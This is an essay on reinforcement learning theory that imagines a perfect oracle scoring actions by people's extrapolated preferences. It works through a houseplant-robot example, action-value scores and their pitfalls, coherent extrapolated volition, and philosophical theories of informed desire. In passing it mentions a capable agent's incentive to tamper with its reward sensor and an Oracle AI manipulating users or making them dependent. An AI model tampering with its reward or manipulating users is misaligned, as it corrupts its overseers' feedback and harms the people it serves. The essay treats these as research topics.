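# Omniscient oracles that score actions by extrapolated preferences: an idealisation in reinforcement learning theory

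## The idea of a perfect judge of actions

Reinforcement learning is the part of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent can learn to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number indicating how well it is doing. Someone has to decide how to produce that number, for example by using the score of a video game or asking people to rate what the agent did. A flaw in the method will affect what the agent learns.

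Suppose instead that the number came from a perfect judge, an imagined oracle that knows all the relevant facts. The oracle scores each action in its situation by people's extrapolated preferences, meaning what they would want if they were better informed and had reflected further. It does not go by written instructions or by what people say they want. The agent learns from these scores.

Nobody knows how to build such an oracle. The thought experiment is to suppose that one exists and consider what would still be hard, including whether the agent would end up acting as well as possible and how much harm its mistakes would do before then.

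### A houseplant and two actions

A household robot looks after a plant while the owner travels. Each morning it can water the plant or leave it alone. The owner left a note asking for water every day, because she thinks daily watering is good for plants. This plant rots if it gets water while its soil is still moist. She would have written a different note if she had known that, and the oracle scores the robot's actions by that different note.

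A *state* describes the situation in enough detail to predict what comes next. The states here are dry soil, moist soil and a dead plant, and the *actions* are watering the plant and leaving it alone. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. "Water every day" and "water when the soil is dry" are both policies. Leike (2016) notes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that most of the literature assumes that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, which makes the environment a *Markov decision process*. More general work drops this assumption. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), for example, a policy takes in the whole history of actions, observations and rewards.

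The *reward* is the number given to a single step, and the agent is meant to accumulate reward over time. Suppose the owner, if fully informed, would score a day at 2 if the plant is thriving, 0.5 if it is drooping and 0 if it is dead, and would subtract 0.4 for the trouble of watering. The plant thrives on days that begin with moist soil and droops on days that begin with dry soil. Watering dry soil makes it moist by the next morning, and moist soil dries out after a day without water.

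Rewards that come later usually count for less. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. With γ = 0.9, tomorrow's reward counts for nine tenths of today's, and a reward ten days off for about a third. The value of a policy is the expected sum of all its future rewards, discounted in this way. (Ebtekar and Cohen also multiply the sum by 1 − γ, which puts it on the same scale as a single day's reward. The figures below leave that out.)

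The quantity that matters most for judging single actions is the *optimal action value*, written $Q^*$. It is the expected total discounted reward of taking an action now and acting optimally afterwards:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the step, $s'$ is the next state, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random outcomes. Nothing about the plant is random, so no averaging is needed and the numbers are easy to check.

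| Soil | Action | Reward today | Next morning | $Q^*$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dry | water | 0.1 | moist | 10 |
| dry | leave alone | 0.5 | dry | 9.5 |
| moist | leave alone | 2 | dry | 11 |
| moist | water | 1.6 | dead | 1.6 |

Watering the dry plant earns 0.1 today and leads to moist soil, where the best action is worth 11, so watering is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 11 = 10. Leaving the moist plant alone earns 2 and leads back to dry soil, so it is worth 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. The best policy is to water when the soil is dry and otherwise do nothing. Starting from dry soil, a robot that follows the owner's note earns 0.1 on the first day and 1.6 on the second, then loses 0.4 a day watering a dead plant. Its discounted total is −1.7, compared with 10 under the best policy.

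In the first two rows, leaving the dry plant alone has the higher reward today, but watering it has the higher $Q^*$. An oracle that reported the day's reward would therefore rank these two actions in the opposite order from one that reported $Q^*$, even though both were omniscient and served the owner's interests. To describe an oracle that "scores each action" fully, we also have to specify which quantity it reports.

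The robot doesn't have this table. If it did, it would face only what Leike calls a planning problem, in which the agent knows the true environment and needs to compute the best policy. In reinforcement learning the environment is unknown, and the agent has to learn about it by acting. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates $Q^*$ from experience, and can do so while the agent follows a suboptimal policy.

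Finding out requires *exploration*, which means taking actions whose scores are not yet known instead of sticking with whatever has worked so far. Leike describes two drawbacks: the agent gives up rewards it could have had right away, and it may fall into traps. *Regret* is the value lost by comparison with the best policy. If the robot leaves the dry plant alone once, it loses 10 − 9.5 = 0.5. If it waters the moist plant once, it loses 11 − 1.6 = 9.4. The dead plant is a *trap*, a state from which the robot can never recover the lost value.

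### Two problems behind one dead plant

The owner comes home to a dead plant. The robot may have learned its task well, but from scores that followed her note instead of what she wanted. Or the scores may have been right, and the robot had not yet learned which actions scored highest. She can't tell which happened by looking at the plant, and the two problems need different fixes.

The *value problem* is to determine which behaviour is good. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, illustrates it with King Midas, who asks that everything he touches turn to gold and loses his food, his water and his daughter. The genie has nothing left to learn and carries out the wish exactly, but the wish misdescribes what the king wanted. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, attribute the difficulty partly to users having only an implicit understanding of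 their own objective. They propose that the agent learn a reward function from interaction with the user and then optimise it, which makes the value problem a separate stage.

The *learning problem* is the problem of getting an agent to find and adopt the behaviour that its evaluations favour. It remains even when the evaluations are right. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that has learned the optimal value perfectly can still behave suboptimally once deployed, because it fails to take the actions that are best according to that value. Ebtekar and Cohen write that to learn an optimal policy in a general environment, an agent must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, including those that lead to irrecoverable states. They add that if the agent survives this, its policy will be near-optimal for an objective that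 doesn't quite match what its designer intended.

Theorists assume a perfect judge of actions mainly because they otherwise can't tell whether a failure comes from how the robot learns or from how its owner's wishes were stated. Suppose a robot looks after a plant that will die if it is watered while its soil is still moist. If the robot follows a note from its owner, the plant might die because the note was badly written. If an oracle scores every action perfectly, any remaining failure comes from learning. For example, the oracle might score an action only after the robot has taken it. A robot that insists on seeing every score for itself will then water the moist plant once and kill it, and no better statement of the owner's wishes would prevent this.

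Experimenters make a similar stipulation. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) replaces the environment's reward with a human overseer who compares short stretches of behaviour and indicates the better one. To measure success numerically, the paper considers the case where a known reward function generates the overseer's preferences, and tests whether the agent earns nearly as much reward as it would by training on that function directly. Where no such function is known, the paper can evaluate the agent only qualitatively. In the measurable case, the experimenters stipulate what counts as good and test how well the agent learns it. The oracle requires a much larger stipulation, because it covers everything people care about.

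The method also has defenders among theorists of AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend. Comments under *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* describe Kosoy as first trying to solve the entire problem while assuming that humans have many convenient properties, then removing those assumptions. Removing the assumptions matters as much as making them, because keeping them would only hide the difficulty.

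### Removing one difficulty at a time

The best-known idealisation of this kind is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner. AIXI removes the limits on computation. It considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to observations and rewards, and gives each one a starting weight, with simpler hypotheses weighted more heavily. In the notation of Ebtekar and Cohen this yields a weighted mixture

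$$\xi = \sum_{\nu} w_{\nu}\,\nu$$

of possible environments ν. Experience shifts the weights towards the hypotheses that predicted it, and at each step AIXI takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward under the mixture. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), a writer on AI safety, compares it to the perfect rolling sphere of a physics exercise. No computer can run it. Leike proves that finite computation cannot even approximate AIXI itself, though it can approach agents that come within a small margin of AIXI's performance.

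An agent with unlimited computation can still fail by exploring too little. Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that such an agent may never become optimal in its true environment, even in the long run, if it believes that exploring would lose it too much reward. A robot that began with a strong enough belief that water kills dry plants would never pour any, so it would never see the evidence against that belief. The plant would droop for ever, at a value of 5 where 10 was possible. Because the robot has unlimited computation, a slow processor cannot be the cause.

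AIXI idealises the learner but takes its reward as given, and nothing in the model guarantees that the reward is a good one. The oracle thought experiment instead idealises the evaluation of actions and makes no assumptions about the learner, which may be slow or ignorant. In *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, Cole Wyeth, a researcher on AIXI, complains that the usual framework assumes perfect alignment to the wrong thing, namely whatever process produces the reward. The thought experiment avoids this problem by stipulating that the process is one the learner should be aligned to.

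The stipulation also assumes that the score reaches the learner unaltered. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a capable agent has an incentive to tamper with its reward sensor, and they propose that agents treat reward as evidence about a utility function instead of as the goal. A commenter on the July 2026 announcement of AIXI Labs, a safety organisation, makes a related objection to the whole formalism, arguing that in practice reward is a signal meant to elicit some behaviour, and that a learner that merely accumulates it has misunderstood the signal. The scores in the thought experiment are clearly meant as signals. The robot is supposed to look after the plant well, and it learns from a high score that it has done so.

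AIXI is also separate from its environment, sending actions and receiving observations through a fixed channel. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examine how the model fails for an agent that is part of its environment. In its simplest form, the oracle is also outside the environment, where the agent's actions cannot affect it.

### Other things called oracles

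The word "oracle" has at least two other uses in neighbouring fields. In AI safety, it often means a kind of machine. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* defines Oracle AIs as confined systems that can only answer questions, and warns that even these are not particularly safe, since they may manipulate users or make them dependent. An Oracle AI might have bad goals of its own, and the discussion is about how to contain it. The perfect judge is a function from situations and actions to numbers, so it has no goals, and the system under study is the agent that receives those numbers.

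In computability theory, an oracle is an imagined device that answers questions no program can answer in general. A halting oracle determines whether any given program will ever stop. Yudkowsky notes that running AIXI would require a high-level halting oracle. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. Such a program could ask the oracle what the program will output and then output the opposite, making any definite answer false. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering such questions with a coin flip. These oracles supply unlimited mathematical facts but nothing else. A halting oracle could not determine whether the robot should water the plant, because the answer depends on what somebody would want.

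### Where the idea turns up

The perfect judge has no standard name, and its parts come from different fields. Moral philosophers have long discussed what people would want under ideal conditions, and reinforcement learning theorists study agents that receive advice about the value of actions. Writers on AIXI come close to combining these ideas, and sometimes decide against using them.

*The AIXI perspective on AI safety*, Wyeth's essay of March 2026, declines to assume such an oracle. Wyeth accepts that essentially every theoretical method idealises something, and asks which forms of access to an AI system researchers could plausibly hope to get. He includes a predictive model they can query, but not the ability to look inside an alien mind and read off a clean object labelled "human values". This is a sound objection to a safety plan that needs the oracle to exist, since such a plan could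 never start. It does not apply to the thought experiment, which assumes the oracle only to see what problems remain.

A commenter on the essay objects that the AIXI model cannot capture *inner alignment*, the question of whether a trained system pursues the objective it was trained on, because the theorist writes the objective in. This objection does apply to the thought experiment. A respondent in the same thread argues that AIXI is not so separate from the problem. The mechanism that produces rewards is part of AIXI's environment, so AIXI has to learn how rewards arise, and a bad hypothesis with too much initial weight could leave it with a lasting false belief about them. The reply seems right as far as it goes, and it applies to the oracle too, because perfect scores don't give the robot a perfect understanding of what earns them. The objection still has force for systems whose training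 instils a different aim, because a model with the aim written in cannot show how that happens.

The question closest to the one the oracle answers appears in the comments under *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI*, another post defending AIXI. One reader objects that AIXI cares about the future directly, when it should care only through what humans want. The reader would have an AI ask what humans, as they exist now, would want it to do now, all things considered, including the action's consequences and whatever the AI might do later. The respondent grants that choosing a utility function aligned with human values is roughly equivalent to the alignment problem, and claims only that AIXI "modularizes" the problem to some extent.

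That question differs from the one the oracle answers only in the phrase "as they exist now". The plant's owner, as she exists now, wants it watered every day. To get the right score for the morning when the soil is moist, somebody has to add to what she knows and decide how much they may add before the preference stops being hers.

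## How preferences could be extrapolated into a score

The plant's owner asks for daily water only because she is wrong about a fact. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a similar case. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky uses the word *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B, and he doubts that giving Fred box A would help him.

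People who think that desires are what make things good need to explain why Fred's corrected desire should count for more than his actual one. They could say that it is more likely to be right, but the philosopher David Enoch objected in 2005 that this answer doesn't suit their view. Changing the battery in a watch makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, no reading could be wrong. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that an uninformed desire is, in a sense, for the option as the person falsely imagines it rather than for the real one. Information about what the option would be like corrects this, and nobody has to know beforehand which option is good. This reply seems enough for plants and boxes, but less clearly so once reflection starts to change the person as well as her information.

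### Adding reflection and other people

Yudkowsky proposed that programmers give a very powerful AI the aim of pursuing what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like their own ideals, and had matured together.

Knowing more covers the example of the boxes. Thinking faster covers conclusions that a person would reach with more time or a better brain. Someone planning to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would prefer a simpler way after another week's thought. Being more the person one wishes to be covers conflicts within one mind. In one example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. In fact, Fred hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified at himself if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Growing up together means that the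 extrapolation includes people's effects on one another, because nobody develops in isolation.

He suggests three rough measures of how far to trust the result, and calls them ad hoc. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when she would not want the banana if she got it but would complain if she didn't. *Distance* is the difficulty of explaining the result to the person as she is now. The distance is short for the owner's corrected wish about watering, since she would agree with it at once. If the distance were long, she would find the result incomprehensible, even though it is her own volition.

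When people's volitions conflict, Yudkowsky considers how strong and clear their preferences are, as well as how many people hold them, so a weak and muddled preference among 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one among 10%. He also thinks preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose our distant future selves had an 80% chance of placing huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we could not follow. That may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably is a reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes. Later in the essay he downgrades these rules to optional, because they might make it too hard to improve on the programmers' first attempt.

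The oracle has to do more than Yudkowsky's AI, because it has to score every action, even watering one plant on one morning. When spread and muddle grow too large, Yudkowsky's AI leaves the question pending, calls a programmer or shuts down instead of guessing. Yudkowsky also thought that, if people ended up living under their extrapolated volition, it should choose a small set of background rules and leave the details of individual lives alone.

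### Asking a better-informed self

Moral philosophers reached similar ideas by asking what makes a life go well for the person living it. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) reconstructs how these ideas developed. The simplest theory is that whatever I desire is good for me. But I may desire a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects, so theorists revise this to whatever I would desire with full information. I might still fail to understand the information, or need to live through an option to know how it would affect me. Theorists therefore also suppose that I can understand the information, have experienced every life open to me, and am competent at choosing means to my ends.

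The informed self is a rather different person from the original. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and enjoys proving complicated theorems. That self's desire to tackle a hard problem has little bearing on what would be good for the labourer.

Peter Railton's solution (1986) was to treat the informed self as an adviser. On his account, a person's good is what she would want her actual self to want if she considered her actual situation with full and vivid information and reasoned without error. The mathematician can then recommend something other than mathematics. Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) gives a comparable account of reasons for action. Sobel suggests that Smith may be relying on a slightly different idea, that someone who forms her desires using accurate information is more rational.

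Shemmer objects that Railton's definition supplies no standard for adjusting the adviser's advice. If the adviser wants leisure for himself and hard work for his actual counterpart, it does not follow that hard work is good for the counterpart, because the adviser may just be perverse. Requiring him to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because benevolence means promoting someone's well-being, which the theory is meant to define. Shemmer instead requires that the advice be reasonable and that the adviser could in principle justify it to somebody the actual person has good reason to trust. He thinks even this version conflicts with ordinary intuitions about well-being.

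Even if the oracle knew everything about the owner and her informed self, it would still need a rule for inferring what is good for the owner from what her informed self wants.

### Whether anyone could compare the lives

A fully informed adviser may also be impossible. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the whole approach is unworkable. In a later paper, he recalls the example that a person can't get an accurate impression of all her possible first kisses, because after the first few she can no longer experience one as somebody who has never kissed anyone. Similarly, an adviser who lived whole lives one after another would carry her experience of the earlier ones into the later ones. If she forgot each life before starting the next, she would end up with verdicts from different points of view, and it is hard to see which point of view should weigh them.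 Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's diagnosis that the limitations the theory removes have a "fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do.

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls the imagined standpoint a "birds-eye point of view", and she too doubts that anyone could occupy it. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper under the same title, explains the difficulty by contrasting a choice between lives with a choice of ice cream. A person has the same tastes afterwards whether she eats liquorice or peach, but a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness each cultivate or stifle the sensibilities needed to appreciate them. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own with which to prefer either.

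Rosati also argues that a person might not care what her adviser wants. For example, someone who lacks empathy may be unmoved by an adviser who has it. Shemmer notes that Rosati is unsure how strong this objection is, since she accepts that the informed standpoint has authority as long as it addresses the concerns that led the person to seek it. Rosati further objects that the theory identifies a person with her current motivations, and so deals badly with questions about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers this second objection by counting personal ideals among those motivations.

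Norlin replies that the chameleon argument raises vexing problems but does not show that the adviser is impossible. He adds that a theorist could require only what the person is *capable* of knowing. The drawback of this seemingly reasonable restriction is that the oracle could know a great deal about the owner's possible lives that would never affect her extrapolated preferences, because she could not take it in.

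Sobel has since become more hopeful. In a review of *From Valuing to Value*, Sobel's 2016 collection of essays, Bramble reports two possible solutions. One is to compare possible futures in pairs, so that no single mind has to hold them all. The other is to rate each life separately by how far it satisfies the preferences the person has within it, giving a score such as 74 percent. Bramble doubts that comparing pairs would yield a reasonably detailed ranking, and he doubts that someone's preferences about her own life are well informed if she knows little about the lives she might have led. Another problem is that the paired comparisons may form a circle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Separate ratings avoid this problem, but they let a person score well easily by wanting very little.

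Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, recommends abandoning these theories but still finds their main attraction undeniable, which is that a person's good should depend on something in that person. None of the objections matters much on a morning when the soil is moist, but they do matter when an action affects what sort of person someone will become. An oracle for everything people care about would have to score many such actions.

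### When the order of reflection matters

Suppose the robot can also prune the plant into a bonsai. The owner has no view about this, so her attitude starts at 0. A year with a bonsai grower would raise it, and a year in an old forest would lower it. Whichever experience comes first changes her attitude by 4 points, and the other changes it by only 2, because the tastes she acquired from the first affect how she responds to the second.

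| Order of reflection | After one year | After two years | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| grower, then forest | +4 | +2 | prune |
| forest, then grower | −4 | −2 | leave alone |

Both versions of the owner have spent a year in each place, and neither is mistaken about the plant. Sobel points out that someone testing ice cream can cleanse the taster's palate and vary the order of the flavours. Nobody can clear away the effects of a year in a forest in the same way. Averaging the two verdicts gives 0, which was the owner's attitude before she thought about it but isn't the attitude of either informed version.

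Letting her choose the order herself may not solve the problem, because she has to choose at some stage of her reflection, and each finished version may prefer the order that produced her. Yudkowsky's definition does include a clause saying that the extrapolation should proceed as we wish it to. But he sees a similar problem with whole procedures. He writes that different satisfactory starting definitions of volition might settle into different self-consistent end points, or might all converge on much the same one, and the programmers choose where to start. The numbers in the table are invented, and how often the outcome of real reflection depends on the order is an open question. An oracle can give a single answer only if the order doesn't matter or somebody has chosen one.

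### Why a ranking is not enough

Suppose the extrapolation succeeds and the oracle has a settled ranking of outcomes, in which a thriving plant is better than a drooping one, which is better than a dead one. The robot finds a bottle of plant feed. Using it gives a 70% chance of a thriving plant and a 30% chance of a dead one, while not using it guarantees a drooping plant.

The ranking isn't enough to decide what the robot should do, because it doesn't show how much better each outcome is than the next. If thriving is worth 2, drooping 0.5 and death 0, the feed has an expected value of 1.4 and the robot should use it. If drooping is worth 1.8, the ranking is the same but the robot should leave the bottle alone. One can find the relative values by asking what chance of a thriving plant, with death as the alternative, the informed owner would consider as good as certain drooping. The answer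 is 25% in the first case and 90% in the second.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s when this method gives consistent numbers. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, apply their result to histories, meaning finite sequences of observations and actions. Let A, B and C be lotteries over histories. Write $A \succsim B$ when A is at least as good as B, and $A \sim B$ when they are equally good. There are four conditions:

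- Completeness: for any A and B, either $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$, or both.
- Transitivity: if $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$.
- Independence: for every probability $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, $A \succsim B$ exactly when $pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C$. Mixing the same third option into both sides makes no difference.
- Continuity: if $A \succsim B \succsim C$, there is some $p$ for which $pA + (1-p)C \sim B$. This is the break-even chance from the plant feed.

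Preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function $u$ that ranks lotteries as they do and that gives each lottery the average utility of its possible outcomes:

$$u\Big(\sum_i p_i h_i\Big) = \sum_i p_i\, u(h_i)$$

The function is unique except that one can multiply it by any positive number and add any constant, so its zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. This doesn't matter for one person's preferences, but it does when two people's scores are added together. Suppose the owner gives a thriving plant 1 and a dead one 0, while her flatmate, who is allergic to it, gives them 0 and 1. The totals tie. Multiplying the flatmate's scores by 10 leaves the preferences they represent unchanged, but the dead plant then wins by 10 to 1. Yudkowsky's strong minority can outweigh a weak majority only if somebody has fixed a common unit, which the theorem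 doesn't provide.

### From utility to accumulated reward

Utility is assigned to a whole history, whereas a reinforcement learner receives a numerical reward at each step. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of these rewards. Bowling and colleagues work out which conditions preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without affirming or refuting it.

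There is a cheap way to make it hold. Let the reward for a step be the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. The four conditions are enough for this, but the reward may then depend on everything that has ever happened. To get a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*. Let $t \cdot A$ be the lottery A with one extra step $t$ placed in front of it. They state the condition in terms of preferences between lotteries, and in terms of utility it comes to this:

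$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big]$$

where $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1. Putting the same step in front of two futures may shrink the difference between them, but it can't reverse it. Preferences satisfy all five conditions if and only if there is a reward $r$ for each step such that

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

with the empty history worth 0. The plant's fixed discount factor of 0.9 is a special case, since here the discount can vary from step to step.

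Preferences can easily violate the fifth condition. Suppose the robot sends the owner a daily photograph of the plant, taken from the left or the right, and she prefers whichever side she didn't see the day before. Yesterday's picture can reverse her preference between the two sides, so no reward that depends only on today's picture can represent what she wants. Adding yesterday's picture to the description of the situation solves the problem. Bowling and colleagues allow for this by letting the reward depend on what the agent's designer observes, which may be more than the agent observes. An omniscient oracle would know yesterday's picture and any other history that affects her preferences.

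A rule with a hard limit is harder to turn into a score. Suppose the owner wants as much growth as possible, provided the chance of flooding the flat below is at most 1%. She prefers ordinary growth with no flood to great growth with a 2% chance of one. Now suppose each option is replaced by a coin flip between it and great growth with no flood. The riskier option now has a 1% chance of a flood, which is within her limit, and it offers more growth, so she prefers it. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example for *constrained* decision problems, where an agent maximises one reward subject to a limit on another, and conclude that such problems don't always fit their notion of a goal. On reflection, the owner might replace her limit with a large penalty for floods, but the theorem gives her no reason to, because it only establishes what follows if she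 does.

### Values that may not form one ordering

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to an earlier step, representing values as preferences at all. They criticise a set of assumptions they call *preferentist*: that people roughly maximise a utility function, that rational agents maximise expected utility, and that an AI system should satisfy the preferences of one person or the combined preferences of many. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, so preferences are not basic. Preferences also change over time and between contexts. Some values may be *incommensurable*, meaning that no common measure covers them. Expected utility theory also puts no limits on which preferences are acceptable.

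One proposal is for AI systems to follow standards suited to their social roles, such as the standards of a good assistant. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards. Many systems would then operate under different norms, and no single system would serve the preferences of humanity as a whole.

A defender of the oracle has decent answers to several of these points. People often behave irrationally, but Bowling and colleagues note that expressing a goal is different from behaving in pursuit of it, and the oracle scores actions by extrapolated preferences rather than by behaviour. If preferences come from reasons, then the extrapolation includes reflecting on those reasons. Yudkowsky says explicitly that his procedure already takes into account any moral argument that would move people. The extrapolation also covers roles. If people would on reflection want a household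 robot to keep to the norms of a good assistant, the oracle gives higher scores to actions that follow those norms. Yudkowsky even allows that humanity might prefer some code that doesn't extrapolate volition at all.

Incommensurability is harder to answer. Completeness allows the owner to be indifferent between two options, but not to lack a preference altogether. Suppose the informed owner considers the bonsai and the untamed plant and finds neither better. If she is indifferent, a slightly glossier leaf on either plant should make her prefer that one. If it wouldn't, she isn't comparing them on a single scale. More facts won't help, since she has them all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention representations that can handle this, including vector and interval utilities. An oracle could report an interval, but when two intervals overlap, the robot has no highest score to aim for.

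An oracle that breaks the tie with a score adds something that wasn't in the owner's preferences. The defender can reply that the robot has to do something with the plant, so it may as well pick either option. That is sensible advice for the robot, but it doesn't show that her values contain the score.

### What the oracle assumption grants

Assuming the oracle means first assuming that, for every action in every situation, there is a fact about how good it is by the extrapolated preferences of whoever counts. This sets aside the worries that no adviser could compare the different lives a person could lead and that some values are incommensurable. Omniscience alone would not be enough, because even an omniscient oracle could not score an action if there were no fact about how good it is.

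The assumption also makes the answer unique. Without it, there could be two omniscient oracles, one for each way the owner's reflection could go, and they would train the robot to treat the same plant differently. Each would judge perfectly by its own standard, so someone would have to choose between them, and that choice is part of the value problem.

The scores also need a *scale*, so they have to satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. If several people count, there also has to be an exchange rate between their utilities. If the scores are sums of rewards for each step, the fifth condition must hold too, for some description of the situation. A robot choosing between actions doesn't need a meaningful zero, because adding the same constant to every action's utility doesn't change which action is best.

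The last assumption, *access*, is that the oracle knows people's preferences and the agent receives its scores unaltered. People who build real systems have to infer preferences from what others say and do because, as Yudkowsky remarks, nobody has a little display on the back of the neck showing their volition. The assumption covers only the scores, so the robot can receive a perfect score for watering the plant today and still have no information about the plant's condition tomorrow.

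## What an action's score has to measure

The oracle's scores can all be true and still lead the robot to behave badly if they don't suit what the robot knows and how it uses them. The robot also has more to work out for itself if the oracle reports the day's reward rather than $Q^*$.

### Three scores for one action

The oracle could report the reward for this step alone, $r(s,a)$, or it could report $Q^*$. It could also count everything that follows the action, given what this particular agent will really do. Theorists write this last score as $Q^\pi$, where π is the agent's policy:

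$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s',\pi(s')) \,\right]$$

A score's *continuation* is the behaviour assumed to follow the action. In $Q^*$, the agent takes the best available action at every later step, while in $Q^\pi$ it takes the actions its policy picks, good or bad.

Here are all three scores for the robot that follows its owner's note and waters every morning.

| Soil | Action | Reward today | $Q^*$ | $Q^\pi$ (waters daily) |
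| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dry | water | 0.1 | 10 | −1.7 |
| dry | leave alone | 0.5 | 9.5 | −1.03 |
| moist | leave alone | 2 | 11 | 0.47 |
| moist | water | 1.6 | 1.6 | −2 |

The last two columns rank the actions differently when the soil is dry. If the robot will act optimally from tomorrow, it should water today. If it will keep watering every morning, it does better to leave the plant alone today, because watering now makes the soil moist and tomorrow's watering will then kill the plant. The oracle should therefore score actions by $Q^*$ if the robot will keep following its advice, and by $Q^\pi$ if it won't.

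A robot that receives only rewards has the most work to do. Watering dry soil gives a reward of 0.1 today and makes a reward of 2 possible tomorrow. To discover this, the robot must learn how soil behaves and plan ahead. The oracle then only has to judge how good today was.

With $Q^*$, the oracle has already done the planning. The robot only has to take the available action with the highest score, so it doesn't need to know that water makes soil moist.

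A robot with $Q^\pi$ can also take the action with the highest score, but doing so changes its policy, so the old scores no longer apply. If the robot acts on the last column, it stops watering altogether. The plant droops for ever, and the robot's value from dry soil rises from −1.7 to 5. The oracle now scores actions under the new policy. Watering dry soil gets 5.95 and leaving it alone gets 5, because the new policy leaves moist soil alone. The robot therefore starts watering dry soil, and its value rises to 10, the best possible. Reinforcement learning theorists call this alternation between scoring actions and changing the policy *policy iteration*. If every score is exact, no round makes the policy worse.

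For a robot that always takes the action with the highest $Q^*$, the second and third scores are the same, because its own continuation is optimal. The two scores can differ for an agent that is still learning or can't carry out the optimal plan.

### Why the scores must not be added up

Most reinforcement learners are designed to maximise the discounted sum of the numbers they receive. This is a mistake if those numbers are values of $Q^*$ rather than rewards.

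Suppose an agent is one step from a goal worth 10. Reaching the goal ends the episode (one run of the task), and the discount factor is 0.9. Going to the goal has a $Q^*$ of 10. Staying put for a step earns nothing and leaves the goal one step away, so its $Q^*$ is 0.9 × 10 = 9. An agent that picks the action with the higher score goes to the goal.

Suppose an engineer feeds the same scores to an ordinary learner as if they were rewards. Going collects 10 and ends the episode. Staying for ever collects 9 at every step, for a discounted sum of 9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 90. Staying for $k$ steps and then going collects $90 - 80 \times 0.9^k$, which increases with $k$. The agent therefore stays one step from the goal for ever and earns no actual reward.

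The error is double counting. Staying gets a 9 only because the agent can still collect the 10 afterwards. Adding up the scores credits the agent with that same 10 at every step it stays, even if it never collects the 10. One remedy is to set the agent's discount factor to 0, so that it takes the action with the highest score now. This works because the oracle's scores already account for what happens later.

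Another remedy is to change the score. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest $Q^*$ available in a state. The *optimal advantage* of an action is the amount by which it falls short of that:

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

Going to the goal has an advantage of 0, and staying has an advantage of 9 − 10 = −1. Staying for ever now adds up to −10, so going wins. This works in general, because $A^*$ is the expected value of $r + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$. When an agent adds these terms up over time, each state's $V^*$ enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and everything cancels except the starting state:

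$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A^*(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] - V^*(s_0)$$

The agent can't change $V^*(s_0)$, so the summed advantages rank policies exactly as the true rewards do. Engineers often add rewards for progress to speed up learning, a practice called *reward shaping*. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, credit Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) with a way to do this that preserves preferences among policies. When the added reward tracks changes in $V^*$, this method gives the advantage.

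According to Marklund and colleagues, Ho and colleagues found in 2015 that human feedback often indicates how good an action is compared with the best one, not how much immediate reward it brings. Ho and colleagues also showed that a learner that treats this feedback as immediate reward can develop an incentive to stay in worthless states.

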